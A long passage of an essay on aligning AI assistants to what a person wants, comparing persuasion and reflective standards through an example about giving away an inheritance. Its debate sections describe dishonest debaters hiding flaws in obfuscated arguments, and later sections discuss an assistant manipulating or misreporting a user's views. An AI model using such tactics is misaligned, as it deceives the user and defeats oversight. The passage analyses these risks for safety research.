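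Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They haven't listed all the merits of both places, but if each chose the argument most likely to win, this one exchange is evidence about the exchanges they didn't have, much as a single game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening moves are good.

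The table lists the versions of the persuasion standard alongside the classes of problem that Irving and colleagues match to each length of debate. To make this match, they replace the human judge with a fast algorithm.

| Messages | Condition on *d* | What a fast judge can settle this way |
|---|---|---|
| None | E(*s*, *d*) | Problems it can solve unaided |
| One | ∃*m*₁ E(*s* + *m*₁, *d*) | Problems where it can check a proposed solution (NP) |
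| Two | ∃*m*₁ ∀*m*₂ E(*s* + *m*₁ + *m*₂, *d*) | Problems where a solution must withstand any single reply |
| Many | ∃*m*₁ ∀*m*₂ ∃*m*₃ … E(*s* + *m*₁ + *m*₂ + *m*₃ + …, *d*) | Anything solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes (PSPACE) |

Counting primes shows where the extra power comes from. Alice states how many primes there are below 1,024 and how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process. After ten splits, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for any problem debate can decide, the judge need only look at a number of places in the transcript that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

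Irving and colleagues call these results analogies. The judge in them is a fixed procedure, but every message changes Ana a little. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge's opinion after each statement. If that opinion is still swinging towards whoever spoke last when the debate ends, the debate isn't working.

Debate may not be a rival to the reflective standard. In the discussion under *Assuming we’ve solved X, could we do Y*, the AI researcher David Krueger says that the comparison with computation assumes a human decision process that everyone already trusts, such as one person who can think for as long as she likes. The AI helpers should let a system reach in seconds the same decisions that this process would take billions of years to reach. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) similarly treats debate as an attempt to approximate what someone would answer with all the world's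 knowledge, unlimited time and a warning about her own biases.

Krueger worries that nobody can check whether the fast version matches the slow one. Researchers can compare the two on questions that the slow process finishes, but they can only hope the match holds for the rest. He imagines two copies of himself, one with AI helpers and one without, who reach different decisions, and he would be more inclined to trust the one without. The post itself raises the possibility that the AI uses trickery during the debate. Unless the definition of human values specifies what counts as trickery, the problem remains, and writing that specification is much of the designer's work. One commenter doubts that helpers can always speed up thinking, because philosophical deliberation might depend on something in the brain that the thinker can't inspect and that changes as she thinks.

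### What happened when people judged debates

The 2018 paper reported one small experiment, with no human participants. Two programs could see a handwritten digit that a third program, the judge, couldn't. One debater named the right digit, the other named a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. When the judge saw six pixels, its accuracy was 59.4% if they were chosen at random and 88.9% if the debaters chose them. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, which makes this kind of debate much easier to judge than an argument in words.

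Later tests, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used language models. Khan and colleagues (2024) had strong models argue about a text that they could read but a weaker judge couldn't. Debate helped the judge, and optimising the debaters for persuasiveness helped further. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had no consistent advantage over having the judge answer the question directly.

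Judges with no view of their own are the easy case. Irving and colleagues asked whether any argument would change the mind of a judge who already believed something false. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this using claims about COVID-19 and judges who already held beliefs about it. Debate improved accuracy by 6.9% overall, but accuracy fell by 1.3% when a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

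Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. About half started with a false general belief about their topic. In the main debate condition, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another condition, a single adviser argued for an assigned statement, whether it was true or false, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within what chance could produce.

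This is encouraging for the idea that opposition matters, but the effect is modest. Guessing would give 50%, so the debate group began below chance and ended not far above it. Some of the gain may come from people who stopped trusting a false belief without learning the truth. On questions about a related subtopic instead of the one debated, accuracy after the debate was 58.4%, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from guessing.

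Voting helped more. Irving and colleagues had suggested using several judges to counter belief bias. When Carro and colleagues pooled people's answers and weighted them by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. But Ana can't use this remedy without giving up the standard's main attraction, because a panel's verdict wouldn't be her own.

Replacing people with AI judges gave mixed results. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. This matters for training because human time is expensive, and Irving and colleagues expected models of the judge to decide most debates. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate may correct a good judge's errors but deepen a poor judge's biases.

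All these experiments score the judge against a known answer, but there is no known answer to how much of her inheritance Ana should give away. Irving and colleagues admitted that someone could believe debate works for questions about pictures of cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for moral questions.

### Hidden flaws and unheard rebuttals

An opponent protects Ana only if it can find what is wrong. Irving told 80,000 Hours in August 2026 how this failed in experiments by Beth Barnes, whom he had hired at OpenAI. Human debaters argued about physics problems before a judge who hadn't seen the problems. Barnes found and fixed several ways to cheat, then found one she couldn't fix. The dishonest debater would make a long, plausible argument with many parts, and neither side knew where the flaw was. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest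 one would ask why nobody could point to it.

Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but her opponent, Bob, only has to estimate the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

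As a simplified example of how this helps, suppose Alice's argument has a hundred steps, all of which must hold, and Bob is sure that one is false but doesn't know which. He gives each step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the conclusion has about a 37% chance of holding, so Bob can doubt it without finding the flaw. But the same calculation can hurt an honest Alice. Even if all her steps are true, Bob's small doubts lower her conclusion to 37%, and she has to show for each step that he is wrong by a single percentage point. The paper acknowledges that the protocol has limitations, and Irving said in the same interview that there is still no good solution to the problem. He added that current models can't keep up an adversarial exchange for more than a few turns before their accuracy falls, so today's experiments provide little evidence about the long debates that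 the theory relies on.

Vanessa Kosoy, who has proposed a learning system built around dialogue with its user, raises a difficulty that better debaters wouldn't remove. An AI can become certain of how a user would respond to a particular question, but in the worst case it can't become certain that no rebuttal would change her response, because no finite set of tests can rule out every rebuttal. The original persuasion standard needed only one successful message, which a single conversation could supply. Adding an opponent requires her response to hold up against every possible rebuttal, so the standard loses much of the testability that made it attractive.

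In the debate game, Bob's resignation has to substitute for the missing proof. He resigns when he doesn't believe anything more he could say would change the judge's mind. His resignation is therefore only as reliable as his ability to think of objections, and if he is a copy of Alice, he may miss the same objections she did.

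## Whether reflection gives one answer, and whether it is the person's own

Just as a flaw in an argument exists whether or not an honest opponent finds it, the reflective standard has to assume that there is a fact about what Ana would endorse after good reflection. This was its main advantage over persuasion, because the assistant can get that fact wrong but can't change it by talking. If two equally good ways of reflecting would lead Ana to different answers, someone has to choose between them, and it could well be the assistant.

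### The same year in two orders

Suppose Ana spends a year deciding how much of her inheritance to give away. She starts by volunteering at a charity, where she sorts donations and makes friends with two of the families it helps. By June she thinks of the money as something she is looking after for people who need it more. In the second half of the year she sees a pension adviser and gets to know an elderly neighbour whose savings ran out at 78. She takes this seriously, but by now she thinks a frugal old age is acceptable if it lets her do something worthwhile. In December she decides to give away two thirds of the inheritance.

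With the two halves of the year swapped, Ana meets the neighbour and the adviser first, and by June she sees the money as what will keep her from having to depend on other people. She then goes to the charity, makes the same friends and is just as fond of them. In December she decides to give a fifth, which is still more than anyone she knows has ever given.

Both Anas end the year with the same facts and experiences, and neither has made an error that the other could point out. The Ana who gives two thirds thinks the other let fear influence her first, while the one who gives a fifth thinks the other got carried away by her new friends. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two versions of the year, and *d* is giving away two thirds, then E(*r*₁(*s*), *d*) is true and E(*r*₂(*s*), *d*) is false.

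This can happen because what Ana learns early affects what she notices later and how much weight she gives it. Velleman raised a related problem for Brandt. Ana could learn the same fact from a sentence, a graph or a photograph, and each may affect her differently, so "all the facts" doesn't fully specify what she takes in.

Ana is a made-up example, but there is evidence that order affects even careful thinkers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups moral puzzles in different orders. The order shifted all three groups' judgements by similar amounts. It also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, such as the principle that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect.

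In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that making people wait and encouraging them to reflect before answering did not reduce the influence of wording or of the order in which cases were presented. They used trolley cases and a well-known puzzle about responses to a deadly disease, in which people tend to choose differently depending on whether the options mention lives saved or lives lost. Participants who had to wait were encouraged to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found effects just as large among people who already knew the puzzles, who said they'd had a stable opinion beforehand, or who claimed expertise on the issue.

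A year of reflection with good advisers may work better than a pause in a questionnaire. But one plausible explanation of the results is that someone who has judged one case then tries to keep her later judgements and her principles in line with it. If so, further thought could make her views more consistent while still leaving them dependent on which case she happened to see first.

### Nothing to check the procedure against

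The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses problems like this to make a general argument against the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. That view had been his own best guess about ethics.

Carlsmith compares people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose goal, making paperclips, sits in a fixed slot in its program. You could make Clippy far more knowledgeable and then check the slot to see that the goal was still there. People have no such slot. Ana has a tangle of beliefs, habits and feelings that pull in different directions, and the reflection procedure has to turn them into something coherent. On the view he is examining, the result *is* what she values. So nobody can reject a procedure for changing her real values, because there is nothing else to compare its result with.

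Full information isn't enough to make one procedure the right one, because learning every fact wouldn't tell Ana how to weigh generosity against security, which was the problem she started with. Designers usually also want the person to be calm, empathetic or free of bias, and each of these requirements is already a judgement about which states of mind deserve trust. Carlsmith asks why we should prefer what a person concludes when calm to what they conclude when emotions run high.

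He also doubts that anyone recognisable could have full information. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe can't explain why to ordinary Joe, who is inclined to create a world of happy puppies. He can only say that the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe developed out of ordinary Joe, but that doesn't settle whether he has seen something precious or has become an alien.

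Asking the idealised self to pick the procedure doesn't help either, because the Ana who gives two thirds will recommend starting at the charity and the Ana who gives a fifth will recommend starting with the pension adviser. Carlsmith points out that someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing too. He also can't find a natural place to stop checking, since even if ten copies of him thought about each step for a thousand years, he would still wonder why there weren't a hundred.

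Railton has a partial answer, because Lonnie's need for water depends on his body and not on the choice of reflection procedure. Ana has some needs like this too. She will need housing and food when she is old, so giving everything away is bad for her under any sensible procedure. But both December decisions leave her housed and fed. Carlsmith's argument is strongest when such needs don't settle the question, which is true of much of what people want help deciding.

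### One adviser for many lives

An older objection is that the fully informed adviser may be impossible. To compare two lives fairly, she has to know what each one is like, and for some lives a description won't be enough. David Sobel argued in 1994 that experience of one life can interfere with her understanding of another. One of his examples is the life of an Amish person who has never known anything else. Someone who has lived in a city can move to an Amish farm, but she can't find out what life there is like for a person who has never lived in a city.

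Sobel also considers letting the adviser forget each life before she starts the next, then giving her all the memories back at the end. She would remember being several people who cared about different things and may have ranked the same lives differently. She would still need a point of view from which to compare the lives, and the memories don't supply one.

Rosati questions whether the verdict would be Ana's own. What someone makes of an experience depends on her character. An adviser who could appreciate every possible life from the inside would need a character very unlike Ana's, without the stubbornness and narrow loyalties that shape how Ana sees things. Rosati doubts that such an adviser's wishes would have any authority over the person she advises. Railton's extra step, asking what the adviser would want for Ana rather than for herself, doesn't help, because the adviser would still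 rely on her own altered character to answer.

Both objections are strongest against the ambitious versions of the standard. Ana can decide about a gift without living every possible life, and she would still be recognisably Ana after a year at the charity. But a designer who settles for a modest procedure instead of full information has to choose which few experiences to include and in what order, which makes the problem of the two Decembers worse.

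In *Choosing for changing selves I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks of himself as a collective of selves whose values can differ. Before becoming a parent, he might value staying child-free more than having a child, and afterwards the reverse. On this view, neither of the December Anas speaks for all of Ana, so a decision has to take both into account. That seems fairer than choosing one of them, but somebody then has to decide how much each self's view should count.

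### Small steps and stopping rules

Someone who faithfully follows a single procedure for reflection might still end up with values they would have hated at the start. Armstrong illustrates this with a story about successive versions of himself. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic. Armstrong 2 has become more altruistic, and makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and somewhat more altruistic towards animals. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should count for more, so he extends equal concern to every sentient creature. Armstrong 4 finds sentience too vague a boundary and includes all living things. Armstrong 5 finds "living" too vague as well, because of things like viruses, and decides to value whatever is worthwhile, including art and beauty. Armstrong 6 reasons that anything might be beautiful to somebody, so he values everything. Armstrong 7 notices that animals keep eating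 each other and destroying valuable rocks, and concludes that he should try to wipe out all life and preserve the remaining objects in an unchanging world.

In Armstrong's example, each version of him approves of becoming the next, but Armstrong 1 is horrified by Armstrong 7. Approving of each step therefore doesn't imply approving of the result, even if each step is sound by the standards of the version taking it. Armstrong considers the objection that Armstrong 7's values are the ones he would reach by following the path he would want to follow. He replies that, now that he knows where that path leads, he will have to want a different one.

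It is harder to say where he should have turned back. One commenter imagines telling an AI never to extrapolate people like this. The AI asks which step is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. The human isn't clever enough to answer and asks for an upgrade, and the AI then asks for a rule about which upgrades are safe.

The story is a weak forecast. Another commenter notices that "value all worthwhile things" is circular, and the Armstrong in the story, who gets smarter at each step, should have noticed this too. Armstrong himself claims only that such drift is possible. A more ordinary version could happen to Ana. She would like to worry less about money. Once she does, she would like to need fewer possessions, and then to depend less on other people. Eventually she depends on nobody, feels nothing about old quarrels, and no longer feels she owes her brother anything.

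In the later post *Values determined by "stopping" properties*, Armstrong blames the rule that ends the process. If reflection ends when the person no longer wants to change, the rule depends only on her state at the end, not on where she started or how she got there. The mythical lotus-eaters satisfy this rule because they are too contented to want to wake up. He compares the drift to a game in which two greedy, short-sighted players take turns undercutting each other's number for a small gain, until both numbers are almost as low as the game allows.

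The suggestion that Ana should stop once her answer has held steady is therefore risky. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* adds that errors tend to end reflection too soon. If someone struggling to reconcile preserving human cultures with respecting individual freedom drops one of these values, perhaps by mistake, she no longer has a conflict to resolve, and the lost value is unlikely to return. Similarly, if Ana persuades herself during one bad week that her old age doesn't matter, that error will make her answer stable.

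### What the replies cost

One reply is to count only what nearly all reasonable procedures agree on. Carlsmith has some sympathy for this. Hardly any plausible version of him would devote itself to eating bricks, so doing so would be a mistake for him even if his idealised selves disagree about much else.

For Ana's gift, that rules out the extremes but leaves everything between a fifth and two thirds open. The assistant would also need a list of reasonable procedures and a way of counting them. Suppose a designer tests ninety schedules that begin at the charity and ten that begin with the pension adviser. As with Ana, the first kind all lead to two thirds and the second kind to a fifth. Two thirds wins by ninety to ten, but only because the designer thought of more schedules that begin at the charity. Requiring every procedure to agree removes the counting problem, but then one eccentric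 procedure on the list can block almost any answer.

Agreement may even be a bad sign. A commenter on Armstrong's story observes that if the process has few possible end points, it may be shaping the outcome more than people's original values are. Armstrong thinks a process that takes ten trillion moral starting points to a thousand end points would clearly be flawed. Another commenter disagrees, because many searches have countless starting points but few good solutions. If there is a moral truth, we should expect reflection to make different people's views converge. But if Ana, her brother and a stranger would all end up giving away the same share of an inheritance, reflection gives one answer and there is little reason to call it Ana's.

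A more personal reply is that Ana's meta-preferences, her preferences about her own preferences and how they may change, should determine the procedure. This is how the reflective standard dealt with Fred, whose hatred didn't count because he disapproved of it. Carlsmith describes a similar case, in which Harriet wants a co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't, and asks why the second desire should take priority. A desire doesn't obviously have more authority because it is about another desire. He also worries that this reply makes people infallible about procedures. Someone might prefer a way of reflecting that locks in her present beliefs before she has learned much, and on this view nobody could say she had chosen badly. Ana may also have no settled preference about whether to start with the charity or the adviser.

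*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) offers some evidence about whether people side with their principles when these conflict with their choices. It studied 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. For each of six simple rules of consistent choice, participants first decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves. Under one rule, for example, someone who picks A over B and B over C gets A over C. The researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, to identify people who would accept any rule. Participants then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30 and saw where their choices broke rules they had accepted. They could change the choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave things as they were.

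People accepted the rules about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time. When a choice broke a rule they had accepted, they changed the choice to match the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict alone in 37%. A procedure that requires Ana to remove every inconsistency may therefore go against what she wants.

The result has held up only in part. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time. People were reliably more willing to correct their choices to fit a rule than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules. One was the A, B, C rule above. The other was that someone who chooses tea from a menu of tea, coffee and juice shouldn't switch to coffee when the juice runs out. The laboratory groups were small, so the lack of a reliable difference for the other four rules doesn't show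 that people stood by their violations. People may also not have understood the more complicated rules, even when shown the conflict.

Bayle and colleagues then ran a preregistered online experiment on the menu rule with 451 people. They accepted the rule 78% of the time, but 51% also accepted its opposite, which suggests that many were agreeing with whatever they were shown rather than endorsing a principle. Those who broke the rule after accepting it corrected an average of 21% of their violations, against 7% for the opposite rule. The difference is real but much smaller than in the original study. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) also notes that such experiments all involve some "education" or "preaching", since somebody has to explain the rule. People's behavior therefore gives some support to letting principles settle the matter, but only for principles they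 can follow, and choices between lotteries worth a few dollars are weak evidence of how Ana would treat a conflict between generosity and fear.

If long chains are the trouble, Ana could stop early. One commenter on Armstrong's story would cap the number of steps between a person and her extrapolated self at two or three, and let the extrapolated self raise or lower the cap. *Values determined by “stopping” properties* proposes a penalty for straying too far from the starting point. The discussion there offers a way to measure distance. Let U be what today's Ana values and V what a later Ana values, both written as utility functions. Then:

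*d*(U, V) = E_U(U) − E_V(U)

Here *d* is distance and E is an expected score. E_U(U) is the expected score by U's standard if a system pursues U, and E_V(U) is the expected score by U's standard if it pursues V instead. For Ana, the distance is the expected loss, by her current standard, if the system pursues her later values instead of her current ones.

This assumes that today's Ana already has a utility function, and if she did, she would hardly need the reflection. Armstrong thinks rough comparisons are still possible, since a being that wants only paperclips is further from us than one that wants only money. But a tight limit on how far reflection can change people's values also holds them to their present faults, including any that come from a bad upbringing. One commenter describes children who learn that adults care more about work and less about play, and who therefore treat growing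 up as a problem to solve. Another imagines an eighteenth-century man who refuses to give black people rights because women would be next. Under such a limit, Ana's brother might go unpaid, because she needs two years and a box of letters to change her mind.

The limit on how far a person's values may change should also be looser for some values than for others. A commenter under the post on stopping rules says he values literature and democracy, but wouldn't mind if his descendants replaced them with something incomprehensible, as long as they were happy and didn't suffer much. To set the right limits for a person, a designer would have to ask which of her values she wants to keep, which brings back all the difficulties of meta-preferences.

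Carlsmith ends up closer to a fourth reply, that some choices are left to the person. He treats his hypothetical selves as advisers he may trust more or less, but who can't decide for him. If he learned that his idealised self was a monster, he could reject it. On this view, Ana might read an account of both Decembers and then decide, and her decision would partly make her the sort of person who gives a fifth or two thirds, instead of revealing who she already was.

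This picture of Ana is attractive, but it gives the assistant very little to aim at. If the answer depends on a choice she hasn't made, the assistant can't find it by modelling her. It has to wait for her to choose, even though she handed over the whole business because it exhausted her. She also can't later discover that a fifth was the wrong amount unless she adopts a new standard. If the assistant writes the account of the two Decembers, it also decides which one she reads about first.

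### Whether persuasion escapes

The persuasion standard doesn't need an ideal Ana, so it avoids Sobel's and Rosati's objections, but it still has the problem of order. Suppose there are five true and relevant points about the gift. The assistant can present one or more of them in any order, which gives 325 possible messages even with the wording of each point fixed. If some messages lead Ana to give two thirds and others lead her to give a fifth, both gifts meet the standard, just as selling and keeping the house both did.

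The reflective standard faces a similar range of possible years, but its designers can fix the schedule before anyone knows the result, or draw it by lot. Under the persuasion standard, the assistant picks the message, possibly after predicting what each option would lead to. In *New circumstances, new values?*, Armstrong (2017) asks what happens when a pleasant ten-minute conversation and brainwashing become the same thing. Partly for this reason, he doubts that restricting an AI to "relaxed conversation" would be enough. People can rarely change each other's core values by chatting, but a much more capable system might.

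The veto reading works better here because it doesn't need a single right answer. But if Ana exercises her veto one step at a time, it has the same weakness as Armstrong's chain. If the assistant persuades her in March to worry less about money, then in April it asks an Ana who already worries less whether she objects to the next change. The reflective formula can at least keep referring back to *s*₀, Ana as she was before the assistant arrived, though in practice the assistant can't consult that earlier Ana once she has changed.

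One commenter on Armstrong's story would simulate an argument between the first self and the last, and accept the last self's values only if the first is convinced. This would have stopped Armstrong 7. A second commenter asks whether being convinced by hypnosis or clever manipulation would count. The first commenter would rule out anything that either self would regard as brainwashing if it had all the facts, but a third doubts that we could specify those facts without first solving most of the original problem.

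All of this assumes that when Ana says yes and gives her reasons, she is expressing her own view. An experiment that the psychologists Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg published in 2012 makes that less certain. They asked 160 people to rate their agreement with 12 statements about moral principles or current moral issues. A hidden trick in the paper questionnaire then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that people's ratings expressed the opposite view. The researchers then asked them to read out and explain some of their answers. Participants missed most of the reversals, 69% of them missed at least one, and many argued coherently for the position they had just rejected.

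Some may have been too polite to object, or may not have cared much about the statements. A 2018 follow-up on political opinions, by a group that included the same three researchers, makes politeness a less likely explanation. Its 140 participants corrected only about half the altered answers, and their opinions were still shifted towards the false answers a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those the researchers had asked to argue for the answer. If the assistant has misreported what Ana said last week, asking her to explain her decision may therefore lead her to adopt the misreported view, even though the request seems like a safeguard.

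## Views that were distorted before the AI arrived

The researchers who swapped people's answers in that experiment could compare them with the originals, but usually there is no original to compare with. Ana's anger at her brother is years old, and there is no record of what she would think of him without it. A distortion is a fault in how someone came to hold a view. An AI can cause one, but most are older than any AI assistant. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that satisfying people's stated preferences can't show whether a system respected their agency or shaped what they want. It also can't show whether a family, a shortage of money or an addiction shaped what they want long before.

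### Four kinds of fault

The simplest kind of distortion is a false belief. Suppose Ana thinks her brother never visited their aunt in hospital, but he went every Sunday. The ward's visitors' book would show that she is wrong. Some false beliefs support a whole outlook. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, describes a low-paid Walmart employee who bases his politics on the belief that he lives in a land of unlimited opportunity, although nobody in his family has gone to college and probably nobody will.

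A person with an addiction or compulsion may still have a sound considered view. A smoker may think she should stop, yet keep buying cigarettes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), addicted smokers can run their own lives in general but be helpless about smoking. A system that learned only from the smoker's purchases would keep ordering cigarettes for her.

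Indoctrination instils a view and also weakens the ability to question it. The philosopher Susan Wolf's example is JoJo, whose father is a sadistic tyrant. JoJo grows up admiring his father's values and shares them completely. He may have no false beliefs about what his father does, and he has no wish to be different.

Adaptive preferences are wants that people have cut down to fit what seemed possible. The term comes from Jon Elster, whose chapter *Sour grapes* (2016) first appeared in 1983. In the fable behind the title, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In Elster's account, this change is unconscious and spares the fox the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. If all that matters is satisfying wants, keeping the grapes from him does no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he was sure he couldn't have them. A value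 learner that watched him would conclude that he dislikes grapes and would never try to help him reach them.

Martha Nussbaum writes about people who may never have wanted what they lack. One of them is Vasanti, a poor working woman in India whose husband abused her, and whose story is retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that some existing preferences, including some that women have about their own lives, are bad bases for social policy. A system with a long enough record could discover that the fox once wanted the grapes, but someone who learned as a child to expect very little may have no earlier want to discover.

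Behaviour alone doesn't show that a preference is adaptive. A fox that knows the grapes are sweet but looks for other food because it can't reach them is only making the best of its situation. For Enoch, the fox's preference is adaptive only if it has convinced itself that it wouldn't want the grapes even if it could reach them. If Vasanti stays with her husband because she has nowhere else to live, she needs a home more than she needs to change her mind. Enoch adds that taking away the best of someone's bad options, without fixing what made them bad, wrongs her further.

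Adapting can also be good for people. Enoch imagines a teenager who would most like to compose great music, finds that she lacks the talent, and comes to prefer philosophy. She hasn't learned anything that makes music less worthwhile, but she stops wanting it because that hurts less. Enoch thinks this is irrational in one respect, much like believing something because someone pays you to, but that it may give her a much better life. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are fully rational, and uses the person's own appraisal to separate the good ones from the bad. A reflection procedure that reversed every adaptation would only bring back the teenager's disappointment.

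### What the two standards do with them

| Distortion | Persuasion standard | Reflective standard |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | One message can correct it, if the person will listen | Full information removes it |
| Addiction | The answer may depend on whether she has just had a cigarette | *r* can remove the craving, but the advice has to suit someone who still has it |
| Indoctrination | It affects which messages work | It may survive any amount of information and time |
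| Adaptive preference | A message helps if it shows her a way to get what she gave up on | It may need experience of having the thing, as well as facts about it |

Under the persuasion standard, a distortion can keep a good argument from persuading someone. When the assistant shows Ana the visitors' book, she says her brother only went because he was after the house. She is too angry to correct even a simple mistake about where he was on Sundays, so on the veto reading he still isn't paid.

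A distortion can also make a bad argument persuasive. Suppose Ana's mother taught her that anyone who keeps what she hasn't earned is a thief. The assistant truthfully tells Ana that she did nothing to earn the house, and she agrees to give everything away. The licence reading permits this, and the veto reading doesn't rule it out.

Adding an opponent to argue the other side won't necessarily help here. When the pitch had only left out the lease, mentioning the lease was enough to defeat it. But when the guilty Ana hears about the lease, she thinks she deserves to lose her flat. She takes the objection as another reason to give, so she still wants to give after hearing it. An opponent can tell Ana what she hasn't heard, but her guilt still distorts how she responds, because every version of the persuasion standard starts from *s*, which includes that guilt.

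The reflective standard also starts from *s*, but *r* can change more about Ana than her knowledge. It won't necessarily remove her guilt, because a conscientious Ana could spend the whole year working out more precisely how little she thinks she deserves. The designer therefore has to specify that *r* removes the guilt, and explain why her guilt is a fault when her generosity isn't, even though she may have learned both from her mother.

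### Asking the person which wants are hers

Programmers can make such decisions without noticing. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) points out that they may build their own assumptions into a system when they make corrections or choose data labels that seem obvious to them. It would be better to find Ana's distortions by consulting her.

Harry Frankfurt's account of autonomy suggests how to identify distortions without deciding whether the desires themselves are bad. A desire is a person's own if she identifies with it wholeheartedly, which means roughly that she wants it to be the one that moves her to act. A smoker who wishes her craving had no power over her doesn't identify with it, so the craving goes on the list of distortions. Yudkowsky's Fred disowns his hatred, so that goes on the list too.

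"Identify" is ambiguous, however. If it means admitting that a desire is part of you, the smoker may identify with her craving after all. If it means approving of the desire, the test excludes too much, because people disapprove of many traits that are plainly theirs. For example, Ana's stubbornness is hers even if she dislikes it.

A more serious objection is that the approval may be as distorted as the desire. If Ana's upbringing could give her a desire, it could also give her the wish to have that desire. Testing the wish requires a third attitude, which needs testing in turn, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes two replies from Frankfurt. He first said that a decisive commitment ends the series. Later he appealed to satisfaction, meaning that the person feels no restlessness or resistance about what moves her. Satisfaction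 ends the series, but a thoroughly indoctrinated person would feel satisfied too.

Enoch tests this with the example of a young woman from a conservative society where women commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers to go hungry, approves of that preference, and has no desire at any level that conflicts with it. Under Frankfurt's test, the preference is her own because her desires agree, but Enoch thinks this agreement makes her less autonomous.

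### Asking how she came to want it

John Christman's test judges a desire by its history. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 2020) quotes his original wording, under which a desire passes if the person "did not resist" its development while attending to the process, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended. In a later version, a desire fails if reflecting critically on how she came to have it alienates her from it, so that she judges it badly or recoils from it. This deals with the case of a hypnotist who implants both a desire and complete satisfaction with having it. Frankfurt's test would accept the implanted desire, but most people would be horrified to learn where it came from.

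The test could help with Ana's guilt. Suppose her mother picked up the rule about unearned money from an employer who used it to avoid paying her properly. When Ana hears this, she may be furious and stop feeling guilty, or she may decide that the rule is sound even though the employer was dishonest. In either case she has judged for herself. The story would fit into a message, so the assistant could also tell it to her under the persuasion standard.

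But Ana's past also shaped the standards she uses to judge the story. Paul Benson raised this problem with the example of an eighteen-year-old student who does well at her studies, has many friends, and spends a lot of time and money on her looks because she has learned that her worth depends on them. Benson doubts that she would have resisted learning this even if she had seen it happening. If someone shows her how she learned it from magazines, she may reply that what she learned is true. The same upbringing produced both her desire to look good and the standards she would use to reject that desire. Defenders of such tests usually add that the reflection must be free of distorting influences, but then they need a list of those influences, which the test was supposed to provide.

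The fault can't simply be that other people influenced her. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out, nobody creates their values from nothing, so a theory has to specify which influences undermine autonomy. Enoch's answer is that adaptive preferences are less than fully autonomous when injustice helped to cause them. The teenager's preference for philosophy can stand, because nobody wronged her, while the hungry woman's is suspect. Enoch's view matches most people's reactions to the two cases, but a designer who adopts it has to decide what is unjust.

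Other philosophers look directly at what the person wants. Thomas Hill describes a wife who always puts her husband's interests ahead of her own, and he thinks she fails to respect herself as a moral equal. For AI, *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) openly gives up neutrality. It proposes competence as the objective, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and would not let people's preferences override these. A published list is at least easier to argue with than judgements hidden in training data. Including lawfulness is awkward, though, since laws have often kept people in subordinate roles.

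A designer can therefore list false beliefs and unwanted cravings without deciding what Ana ought to value, beyond assuming that she is better off with the truth. Thorough indoctrination is different because it trains the person's own judgement, so it also influences any test that relies only on that judgement.

### Marta and the form

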